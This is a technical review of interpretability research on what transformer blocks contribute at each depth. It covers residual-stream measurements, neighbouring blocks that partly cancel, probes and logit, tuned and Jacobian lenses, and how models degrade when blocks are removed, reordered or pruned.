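The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 behave similarly. The cosine also follows this pattern in the Qwen 3 models, but the relative contributions decline less in the later blocks. In Qwen 3 32B, the early blocks add less than the late ones, so the two measures don't always change together.

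Other groups found much the same pattern in more models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tested 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, on three sets of problems. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and problem set, the cosine turned positive between 56% and 75% of the way up the stack. Neither the model's size nor the reasoning training moved this point consistently. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) repeated both measurements on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models. Later blocks again tended to add less, though in Phi-1 the trend in the cosine was reversed. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the outer blocks of Qwen3-8B-Base tend to reinforce the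 stream, while the middle ones write more perpendicular or opposing vectors.

### Skipping a block: current and future tokens

Csordás and colleagues tested whether later blocks use what a block adds. They ran each prompt twice, once normally and once skipping a block, and measured how much the contribution of every later block changed. They recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts so that they would detect a block that matters only occasionally. Skipping a block in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly affected what later blocks added, but skipping one in the second half had much less effect.

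Skipping a late block still changed the output probabilities for the current prediction about as much as skipping an early block did. (This result is also a maximum, so it doesn't show that every late block matters for the typical token.) The late blocks therefore seem to do important work, but largely independently of one another.

A small contribution to the residual stream can have a large effect on the output. In a model of width 4,096, the final normalisation gives the stream a norm of about 64, if we ignore the learned scales. A contribution 5% as long as the final stream therefore has a length of about 3.2 after normalisation. If it points along the difference between the unembedding rows of two candidate tokens, and this difference has length 1, it shifts the gap between their logits by about 3.2, which multiplies the odds of one token against the other by about 25. A much longer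 contribution at right angles to this difference would change the gap only through its effect on the normalisation.

The results were very different for future tokens. When the researchers skipped a block only up to a chosen position, skipping most blocks in the second half had almost no effect on later blocks' contributions after that position, and affected the predictions there much less than skipping early blocks did. The architecture guarantees this only for the last block, whose contribution never enters the KV cache. A block just past the middle of Llama 3.1 70B has more than 30 blocks above it that could carry its contribution to later positions, so training must have produced a model that makes little use of this route.

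A late block could affect a whole reply by changing its first word. For example, it could make "Sorry" more likely, and the rest of a refusal might follow because that word is now in the text. The experiment kept the text fixed, so its measure of effects on future tokens would not include this.

The logit lens gave a picture consistent with these results. In Llama 3.1 70B, the lens's predictions began to converge on the model's final ones at about the depth where the other measures changed. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token. In Qwen 2.5, the agreement between the measures is looser. Hu, Zhou and Zhang recorded the relative depth at which three things happened: the cosine turned positive, the divergence between the lens's prediction and the final one fell below half its maximum, and the overlap between their top five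 tokens passed 0.3. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, they found:

| Model | Blocks | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halves | Top-five overlap passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and the paper acknowledges that the lens measures are unstable. Still, in the three larger models the cosine changes well before the lens's prediction resembles the final one, so the two are separate events.

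### Whether deeper models compute anything new

Models seem to gain something from having more late blocks, though it's unclear what they gain if those blocks mostly refine a prediction. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after they controlled for width.

They then tested whether a deeper model does new kinds of computation or spreads the same ones over more blocks. They compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 blocks, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of depths, they trained a separate linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller model's. Predictions were best between matching relative depths, so the stream halfway up the small model best predicted the stream halfway up the large one. They infer that the larger model is more or less a stretched version of the smaller one. However,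 they tested only one pair of models, and their error measure depends mainly on the largest components of the stream, so the maps could miss a new computation that writes a short vector.

They also looked for signs that harder problems use more depth. Later blocks were no more influential when maths problems were harder or when questions required the model to combine more facts. In a related test, they replaced the stream at a single token with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic prompt, this disrupted the answer only when done in the first half of the model, and the numbers for later steps of the calculation did not matter any deeper into the model than those for earlier steps. If the model solved the problem one step at a time, with each block building on earlier results, the later steps should have needed later blocks.

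Curth and colleagues partly dispute this conclusion. They used stories about family relations that require the model to combine two to ten links, with an answer that is always a single token. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed plausible answers several blocks earlier for short chains than for long ones. Curth and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

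Fine-tuning results are mixed too. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic and found that its use of depth on individual examples barely changed. Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories. These models used more of their depth for longer chains, but they lost their general language ability. A fine-tuned behaviour may therefore not use the same depths as the base model's other abilities.

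### Neighbouring blocks that partly cancel

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared blocks' contributions with one another, rather than with the whole stream as in the measurements so far. For about 100,000 tokens of text, they computed the cosine between the contributions of every pair of blocks at the same position. The cosine between neighbouring blocks averaged about −0.2, with typical values from −0.3 to −0.15 and some as low as −0.4. For comparison, two random vectors of width 4,096 usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. For blocks that aren't neighbours, the cosines were mostly around zero or positive, as expected if blocks simply built on one another's contributions.

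The effect appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, mainly in the first two thirds of the blocks. It was absent in GPT-2 and the Phi models. The effect develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of pretraining, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then strengthened.

Blocks 10 and 11 could have opposite contributions just because both respond to something else in the text. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one block's contribution up or down before the next block read it. The next block's opposition increased nearly linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next block sometimes added some of it back, particularly early in the model. This resembles the compensation that Gong and colleagues saw when they removed attention heads from GPT-2 small.

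The next block also opposes only some of what the previous block added. The paper approximates the next block as a linear function and examines the 50 directions that made up the largest share of the previous block's contribution. These directions tended to fall into two clusters, one where the next block subtracted about as much as the previous block had added and one where it added roughly half as much again. The paper proposes that a block writes several candidate features and the next block, having gathered more context, removes the wrong ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a block might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". This fits the finding that corrections are more frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, but the paper doesn't test the explanation directly.

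Cancellation makes the size of a contribution a weaker sign of its importance. In an extreme case, block 10 adds a vector of length 10 and block 11 subtracts nine tenths of it. Both would rank among the largest contributors, yet together they add a vector of length 1. Typical cancellation is much milder. If two neighbouring contributions have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first, and their sum is 1.26 times as long as either one, compared with 1.41 times if they were at right angles. Most of a typical contribution therefore remains after the next block. But the correction is selective, so the next block might entirely remove the feature a researcher cares about.

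The correction could also explain some of the mid-depth pattern. A block whose output opposes its predecessor's tends to have a negative cosine with the stream, because the stream contains the predecessor's output. And when Csordás and colleagues skipped an early block, the next block's output may have changed partly because it had less to correct. Neither study measured how much of the pattern the correction explains.

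A large norm can overstate a block's effect even without cancellation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that blocks read a normalised stream, so the stream's direction matters far more than its scale, and one coordinate can become very large without changing much of what the next block computes.

A partial remedy is to measure a group of blocks together, by subtracting the stream entering the group from the stream leaving it. This difference already accounts for cancellation inside the group, but it can miss a useful feature that exists only briefly. For example, a feature that block 10 writes and block 11 erases can still reach later tokens through block 11's attention, because block 11 computes its keys and values before it erases the feature.

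## What can be read from the residual stream at each depth

Researchers can't tell what information a contribution carries from its length and direction, so they run a model on labelled texts, save the residual stream after every block and test at which depths they can recover the labels. They can recover many properties after most blocks.

### Training a probe at each depth

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, took 300 objects and 20 properties that people often mention when describing them, such as being edible. Bogdan gave Llama 3.2 3B a short text for each object, such as "An apple", and saved the vector at "apple" at each of the model's 28 blocks. For every depth $l$ and every property, a linear probe then computes

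$$\text{score} = w_l \cdot h_l + b_l$$

and predicts "edible" if the score is positive. Training adjusts only $w_l$ and $b_l$, and the language model's own weights stay fixed. Bogdan used support vector machines, which choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Each probe trained on five sixths of the objects and predicted the labels of the rest, in rotation. Plotting the accuracy against depth shows where the property is easiest to read.

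Reading the residual stream takes little compute, because a single run of the model gives the stream at every depth and position. Researchers can also probe a reply after the model has written it. As *How Much is Left?* (2026) points out, later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so feeding the finished text back in reproduces the vectors from when the model generated it.

A probe can succeed by memorising words. If "apple" appears in both the training and test examples, the probe may have learned only that "apple" goes with "edible". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probes do almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, their accuracy on the real labels mostly reflects their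 capacity to memorise.

### The logit lens and its corrections

The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the stream at an intermediate depth:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l).$$

Using the logit lens amounts to setting the contributions of all later blocks to zero. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions converged fairly steadily on the final one. It works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo 2.7B in which the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

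The logit lens can give a nonsensical reading at an early block even when the stream already holds a prediction, because training only applied the output layer to the stream after the last block. Later blocks may add much the same vector to the stream whatever the text, and the lens leaves that vector out, which pushes all its predictions towards certain tokens. The direction that encodes a feature can also change with depth. If "Paris" lies along one direction at block 10 and another at the end, the lens will miss it at block 10 even though a probe could find it.

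Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both problems. At each depth, it learns a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, and applies the logit lens to $A_l h_l + b_l$. The lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution, not the correct next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning information the model lacks. In most of GPT-Neo's layers, the logit lens's average prediction diverged from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, and the tuned lens greatly reduced this bias. Tuned lenses also transfer reasonably well to fine-tuned models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

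Matching the final output has a drawback if the aim is to see intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces $A_l$ with an average derivative:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

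The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. $J_l$ therefore estimates how a small change to the stream at one depth typically affects what the model outputs at that position or later in the text. The highest-scoring words are those the current vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ leaves the vector unchanged.

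Most of Gurnee and colleagues' results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at intermediate depths, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When they swapped the stream's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time. The same directions can thus both predict words the model might output and carry intermediate results that later blocks use.

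*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that researchers should expect something like this, because a computation spanning several blocks must pass its intermediate results through the stream. The swaps add evidence that later blocks use these particular directions. But the lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and its directions account for at most a tenth of the variance in the stream. Its readings are also not forecasts of the next token. In an example from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the lens showed a plausible intermediate result but did not give the next token, 15, the highest probability.

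### The proposed stages of processing

The idea that transformers process text in stages predates today's large models. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues probed BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions. According to Henry's summary in *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), they found that shallow layers mostly encoded syntax and deeper layers mostly encoded meaning.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes four stages of processing in models that predict the next token, based on 16 models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights. In the first stage, detokenisation, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Early blocks attend disproportionately to nearby tokens, and one early head in Pythia 2.8B carries information from the first pieces of a word to its last piece. Deleting the first block ruins the predictions,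 while models tolerate the loss of most middle blocks much better.

The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model computes what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early blocks, peaked near the middle and then fell. Where accuracy peaked, the logit lens still spread probability over many tokens.

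From about the middle of the model, the lens's predictions narrow, in a stage Lad and colleagues call prediction ensembling. MLP neurons that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens become common and are most frequent at about 85% of the depth. Near the end, they are outnumbered by neurons that strongly lower the scores of particular tokens. Lad and colleagues call this last stage residual sharpening and suggest that it removes features no longer useful. When they twice ran groups of five blocks from the second half of a model, its predictions became more concentrated. The version published in 2025 renames the last stage "residual calibration" (Lad et al., 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, abstract).

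The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages is the weakest. A vague logit-lens reading could mean that the stream contains no prediction yet, or that it contains one in a form the output layer can't decode. Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found that predictions improved with each layer, which looks more like gradual refinement than a late start. However, measurements made without a lens show that the contributions of the blocks in Llama 3.1 also change character around the middle. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can overlap in one block and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

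Other measurements divide the stack differently. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes three phases. Gurnee and colleagues also find three regions, but their main one runs from about 38% to 92% of the depth, across most of Lad and colleagues' last three stages. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise before this region, and its readings switch to the next token after it. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the noise may come from a failure of the lens rather than a lack of content in the early blocks. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, describe work by Emily Cheng and colleagues on a middle phase in which the stream varies in more independent ways. In that phase, surface features of the text become harder to recover, while syntax and meaning become easier to recover.

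### Concepts that form over a range of depths

Bogdan found that probe accuracy often lacks a single clear peak across layers. Researchers often detect or alter a property at the "best layer", where a probe is most accurate, but this makes less sense when there is no clear peak. In Llama 3.2 3B, properties of single objects were most readable in layers 2 to 7, then became less readable until the final layers, where readability rose again. Relations between two objects were most readable in layers 8 to 12, and analogies between pairs in layers 10 to 15. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, the readability of relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33.

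The peak also depends on where in the text the probe reads. Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after the objects and probed the last word of the filler. The probes still did better than chance, but their performance now peaked in deeper layers. Attention may have carried the relation to the last word in those layers, so they did not necessarily work it out themselves.

Bouwens (2026), in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, tried to rank types of task by the depth at which they become readable. The study used 215 prompts from 16 categories, about 13 per category, and trained 128 probes on four models. Spatial navigation and logical reasoning became readable earlier than some other categories. However, with only 16 categories to rank, the study had an 80% chance of detecting agreement between two models only if their rank correlation was about 0.65 or higher (1 means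 the same order and 0 means no relation). Rescaling the activations differently also produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.10 with the original. Bouwens therefore draws conclusions only about broad early, middle and late trends.

Henry makes the most explicit case against the best layer. For texts that do and don't express a concept, such as credibility or negation, Henry measures the separation at layer $l$:

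$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B)}}.$$

The separation between two groups at each layer is the distance between their average vectors divided by the typical spread within a group. A "concept allocation zone" is the stretch of layers between one dip in this ratio and the next. Across 35 models and seven concepts, each concept had an average of 2.2 zones per model. In Pythia 1.4B, for example, the separation for the order of events in time peaked at 17% of the depth and again at 50%. For concepts with two peaks, the directions that separated the groups were quite different at each peak, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41. A probe trained at one peak might therefore work poorly at the other.

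The multiple peaks are better supported than the theory around them. Henry's method assigns every layer to a zone, so it could not have found that a concept forms in a single layer. Henry made seven predictions and confirmed none. One was that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models. The typical model's order had a correlation of only 0.05 with the consensus when Henry ordered concepts by their highest-scoring zone, but 0.43 when Henry ordered them by the zone containing their tallest peak. In a small behavioural test, removing a concept's direction at its peak was no more effective than removing it at comparable layers elsewhere.

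### Readable at a block, but written earlier or never used

Even a single clear peak wouldn't show that the block there stores the property, because the stream carries information forward. Suppose that after block 5, the vectors for edible and inedible objects differ by 4 units along some direction. If no later block writes along that direction, they still differ by 4 units after block 25, and a probe can read the property there. Information stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring blocks partly cancel each other's contributions, so *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* goes too far when it states that the additive stream ensures this preservation.

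In an extreme case, a probe doesn't help in choosing between layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, that was perfectly accurate at every layer, although the layers were not causally equivalent. Probing each block's contribution separately, as Bogdan also did, gets closer to what the block adds, but the block may add a copy of something already in the stream.

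The model may also never use what a probe reads. Control tasks can't rule this out, because they test only whether the probe has memorised its examples. The more direct test is to change the stream and see whether the output changes. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers erase the information that a probe found. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the simplest version replaces $h$ with

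$$h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w$$

and lets the later blocks run as usual. Elazar and colleagues found that a property's readability need not correlate with how much its removal harms the model's performance. The test needs a comparison too, such as erasing a random direction, because any change to the stream might do some damage.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this kind of test to a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. They asked the model to judge statements true or false, but instructed it to answer incorrectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a few active features out of thousands, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. On statements not used for the ranking,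 removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 12% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. In the main experiment, the figures were up to 27%, 6% and 1%. Alignment with the probe is therefore some evidence that the model uses a feature, but it is far from reliable.

Adding a probe's direction to the residual stream, known as steering, often has no effect. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models at eight points in training. Probes were nearly perfect from the first point, when the largest model's answers were still close to chance. But steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. Xun changed only one place in the model at a time, so other ways of steering might have worked. Still, the result shows that steering with a probe's direction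 can fail even when the probe reads the property accurately.

Whether a model uses the information can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in, and their lens showed the language's name about equally often in four kinds of task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the stream. The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still tell whether someone had inserted a French sentence.

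Neither outcome of such an experiment shows which block wrote the information. If erasing a direction after block 25 stops a behaviour, a later part of the model uses that direction, but a much earlier block, such as block 5, may have written it. If the behaviour continues, the model may have the same information along another direction, or attention in earlier blocks may already have copied it to later positions. To find out what a block contributes, researchers have to remove or replace the block itself.

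## What fails when blocks are removed

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a block is to run the model without it. Researchers have removed single blocks and half of a model's blocks at once, often to make models smaller and faster. Removing a quarter of a model's blocks barely lowers its scores on some tests, but removing a single block ruins its scores on others.

### Ways to take out a block

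A model that skips block 20 passes the stream from block 19 straight to block 21, so $h_{21} = h_{20}$. Researchers also call this zero ablation, and they apply it to single sublayers, heads and neurons too. Pruning deletes blocks from the saved model, usually several at a time. The pruned model computes the same output as a model that skips those blocks at every token, but it needs less memory and time. Some researchers then fine-tune the pruned model to repair the damage, a step called healing.

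Mean ablation replaces a contribution with its average over many tokens or texts. Using it instead of skipping a block matters if the block adds much the same vector whatever the text. Skipping removes this constant part too, and later blocks were never trained without it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses mean ablation to avoid feeding the model such unusual activations. It ablates one part of a logic problem at a time, one layer at a time. In Qwen3-8B, the early layers mattered most for the stated facts, the middle layers for the logical expression and the late layers for the query. The order was the same in the other models tested, though the depths differed.

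Both methods can push the model towards one answer instead of only removing a signal, as Ahmad and colleagues show for single neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 when a statement is true and 1 when it is false. The midpoint, 2, favours neither answer. Setting the activation to 0 overshoots, pushing the model further towards "false" than a false statement would. Mean ablation gives a value near the midpoint on average, but it can miss badly for a particular pair of statements, especially if the neuron's two activations are close together. Skipping a whole block changes thousands of numbers at once, so it probably overshoots in some directions and not in others.

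### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that image networks with residual connections keep working when a layer is removed, while networks without these connections do not. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on transformers in 2023 and measured the effect on perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average error per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Deleting the first layer was very damaging, but deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

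Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text. They deleted each block in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring blocks, so that block 11 ran before block 10, for example. The models generally kept between 72% and 95% of their prediction accuracy, and models with more blocks tended to keep more. The exceptions were at the ends of the stack, where deleting the first block made a model spread its probability over a great many tokens, and swapping the last two blocks did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the stack, swapping two blocks did less harm than deleting one.

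Lad and colleagues regard the first block as an extension of the embedding. They suspect the middle blocks are robust because residual connections let training build many short, overlapping paths through the network, none of them essential. GPT-2 may be more robust than Pythia because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or because its blocks have fewer weights.

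A block's position affects these results regardless of what the block does. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that deleting an early block should do more damage than deleting a late one, because it changes the input of more blocks. Early blocks would therefore tend to look more important even if every block did equally useful work. If deleting a block causes a failure, the block may have done something essential, or the later blocks may simply have been unable to handle unfamiliar input.

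Middle blocks seem to handle unfamiliar input fairly well. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the middle blocks of Llama 2 7B without retraining it and compared average scores on five benchmarks. Running the blocks in a random order did relatively little damage. Reversing them did more, followed by running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results, and then by leaving them out. So a block still adds something useful when its input comes from a different block than it did in training. Replacing all the middle blocks with copies of the centre one did by far the most damage, even more than leaving them out, because the repeated copies pushed the stream away from anything the final blocks had received in training.

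The damage also depended on the task. Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell fastest under most of the changes. In one example, the side-by-side version of the model set out a shopping problem correctly but then calculated 42 × 3 as 142.

### Block Influence and ShortGPT

Testing every block by deletion takes many runs, so Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed a score that needs only the intact model. The Block Influence of block $l$ is one minus the average cosine between the stream entering the block and the stream leaving it:

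$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}\right].$$

Suppose the stream is $(5, 0)$ and the block adds $(0, 1)$, which is at right angles to the stream and one fifth as long. The new stream is $(5, 1)$, with length $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$. The cosine between the old and new streams is $5/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.981$, so the Block Influence is about 0.019. For short perpendicular contributions, halving the length cuts the Block Influence to about a quarter. If the block instead adds $(1, 0)$ or $(100, 0)$, the stream keeps its direction and the Block Influence is zero.

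A Block Influence of zero makes some sense for a contribution parallel to the stream, because the next block reads a normalised stream and would receive the same input without it. But the contribution also lengthens the stream, which dilutes everything that later blocks add, so removing it isn't harmless. Short perpendicular contributions are a bigger problem for the score. A contribution 5% as long as the final stream can multiply the odds between two tokens by 25, yet its Block Influence is only about 0.001. The score also falls with depth in any model whose stream keeps growing, which Men and colleagues derive as a reason to expect redundant late blocks.

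The last block did not fit this expectation. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity on a sample of books from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention sublayer raised perplexity to 7.65, and removing only its MLP raised it to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest treating the final MLP as part of the output layer.

Pruning the blocks with the lowest scores removed ten neighbouring blocks out of 40 from Llama 2 13B, numbers 26 to 35. The model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, fell from 55.0 to 52.2 according to the paper's introduction, or to 54.7 according to its main table. Llama 2 7B lost nine of its 32 blocks and kept 86% of its average score over 13 benchmarks, but the results varied widely between benchmarks. On two of them, the intact model already scored at about the level of guessing, so its scores had little room to fall. On XSum, which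 asks for a one-sentence summary of an article, the score dropped from 19.4 to 0.67.

Removing nine blocks from Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 but barely changed its MMLU score, which went from 43.2 to 43.4. Multiple-choice tests only require a model to rank a few options, so it can keep its score even when it has become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Pruning half of a model

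Gromov and colleagues pruned more heavily and scored groups of blocks instead of single ones. To remove $n$ blocks, they looked for the run of $n$ neighbours that turned the stream through the smallest angle, comparing the stream before the run with the stream after it at the last token:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+n}\rVert}\right).$$

This comparison accounts for any cancellation inside the group. The study tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, and healed each pruned model with LoRA on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text.

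MMLU scores stayed almost flat as more blocks were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing about 45% to 55% of the blocks in the Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The healed models' error in predicting web text rose slowly and smoothly, even where MMLU scores collapsed.

Removing any blocks at all from Llama 2 70B lowered its scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The length of the answers does not seem to explain this. HellaSwag requires no written answer, and when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its score stayed flat under pruning, much as it did without written reasoning, though it started at only about 43% rather than 69%.

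Gromov and colleagues conclude that shallow blocks probably play a critical role in storing knowledge, while deeper ones matter for computations such as mathematical reasoning. Pruning can't establish the claim about knowledge. The experiment shows the model can answer MMLU questions without certain deep blocks, but those blocks may still hold copies of the same knowledge, since removing one of two redundant parts has no visible effect.

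### Whether healing reconnects or reteaches

A healed model may have relearned what it lost, so its score doesn't measure what the removed blocks did. Healing could work because the remaining blocks still have the lost ability and only need to adjust to their new input, or because training teaches them the ability again.

For the MMLU results, adjustment is the more plausible explanation. The healing text was less than 0.02% of the more than two trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, far too little to reteach facts from 57 subjects. Healing also made only a modest difference to MMLU scores when the researchers chose which blocks to remove by angle. When they simply removed the deepest blocks except the last, the model did badly without healing, but after healing the two methods performed about equally well. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join and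 doesn't add knowledge.

Healing can't always repair the damage. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on science questions after skipping some of its middle blocks. The fine-tuning improved performance when they had skipped fewer than 30% of the blocks and worsened it when they had skipped more.

Mathematics is much harder to restore than multiple-choice accuracy. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the blocks from several models and trained what was left of each on answers the intact model had written. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 63% on tasks that require a written solution. Under more favourable conditions, they trained all the pruned models' weights on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems. Llama's GSM8K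 score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

Since the models in this last experiment trained on the skill they had lost, relearning could account for much of the recovery. The part that didn't come back is easier to interpret, because it shows that the remaining blocks could not readily take over the work, at least with this much training. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public model made by removing half of Llama 3.1 8B's blocks and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After some further fine-tuning, it solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems, about half the original model's rate. They call this only suggestive, because the public model differs from their own pruned models in how many blocks it lost, how those blocks were chosen and how it was trained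 afterwards.

### The blocks that mathematics needs

Pruning many blocks at once can't show which of them a task depends on, so Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one block at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by setting all its attention and MLP weights to zero. To see whether later training changes which blocks matter, they tested four versions of each model: the original pre-trained model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested each version on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, 500 harder problems from MATH500, and 1,000 trivia questions.

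On the maths problems, a few blocks mattered most, mainly block 23 of 28 in Qwen and blocks 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama. Removing one of these critical blocks lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%. On the trivia questions, removing a single block lowered accuracy by at most 10% to 30%, excluding the very first blocks, without which the models could not write coherent text. The same blocks were critical in nearly all the versions of each model and at all five levels of difficulty. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training determines which blocks mathematics depends on and that later training largely preserves this dependence.

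Removing the sublayers separately showed that almost all the damage at Llama's block 18 came from losing the MLP. At Llama's block 15 and Qwen's block 23, losing either sublayer caused damage.

Scoring could partly explain the contrast with trivia. A trivia answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the reply, while a maths solution fails if any step goes wrong. If removing a block lowered the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 80%, the success rate on an eight-step problem would fall from 66% to 17%, a much larger drop than on a one-step question. Shrestha and colleagues ruled this out as the whole explanation. When they gave the models short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer, removing single blocks near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially.

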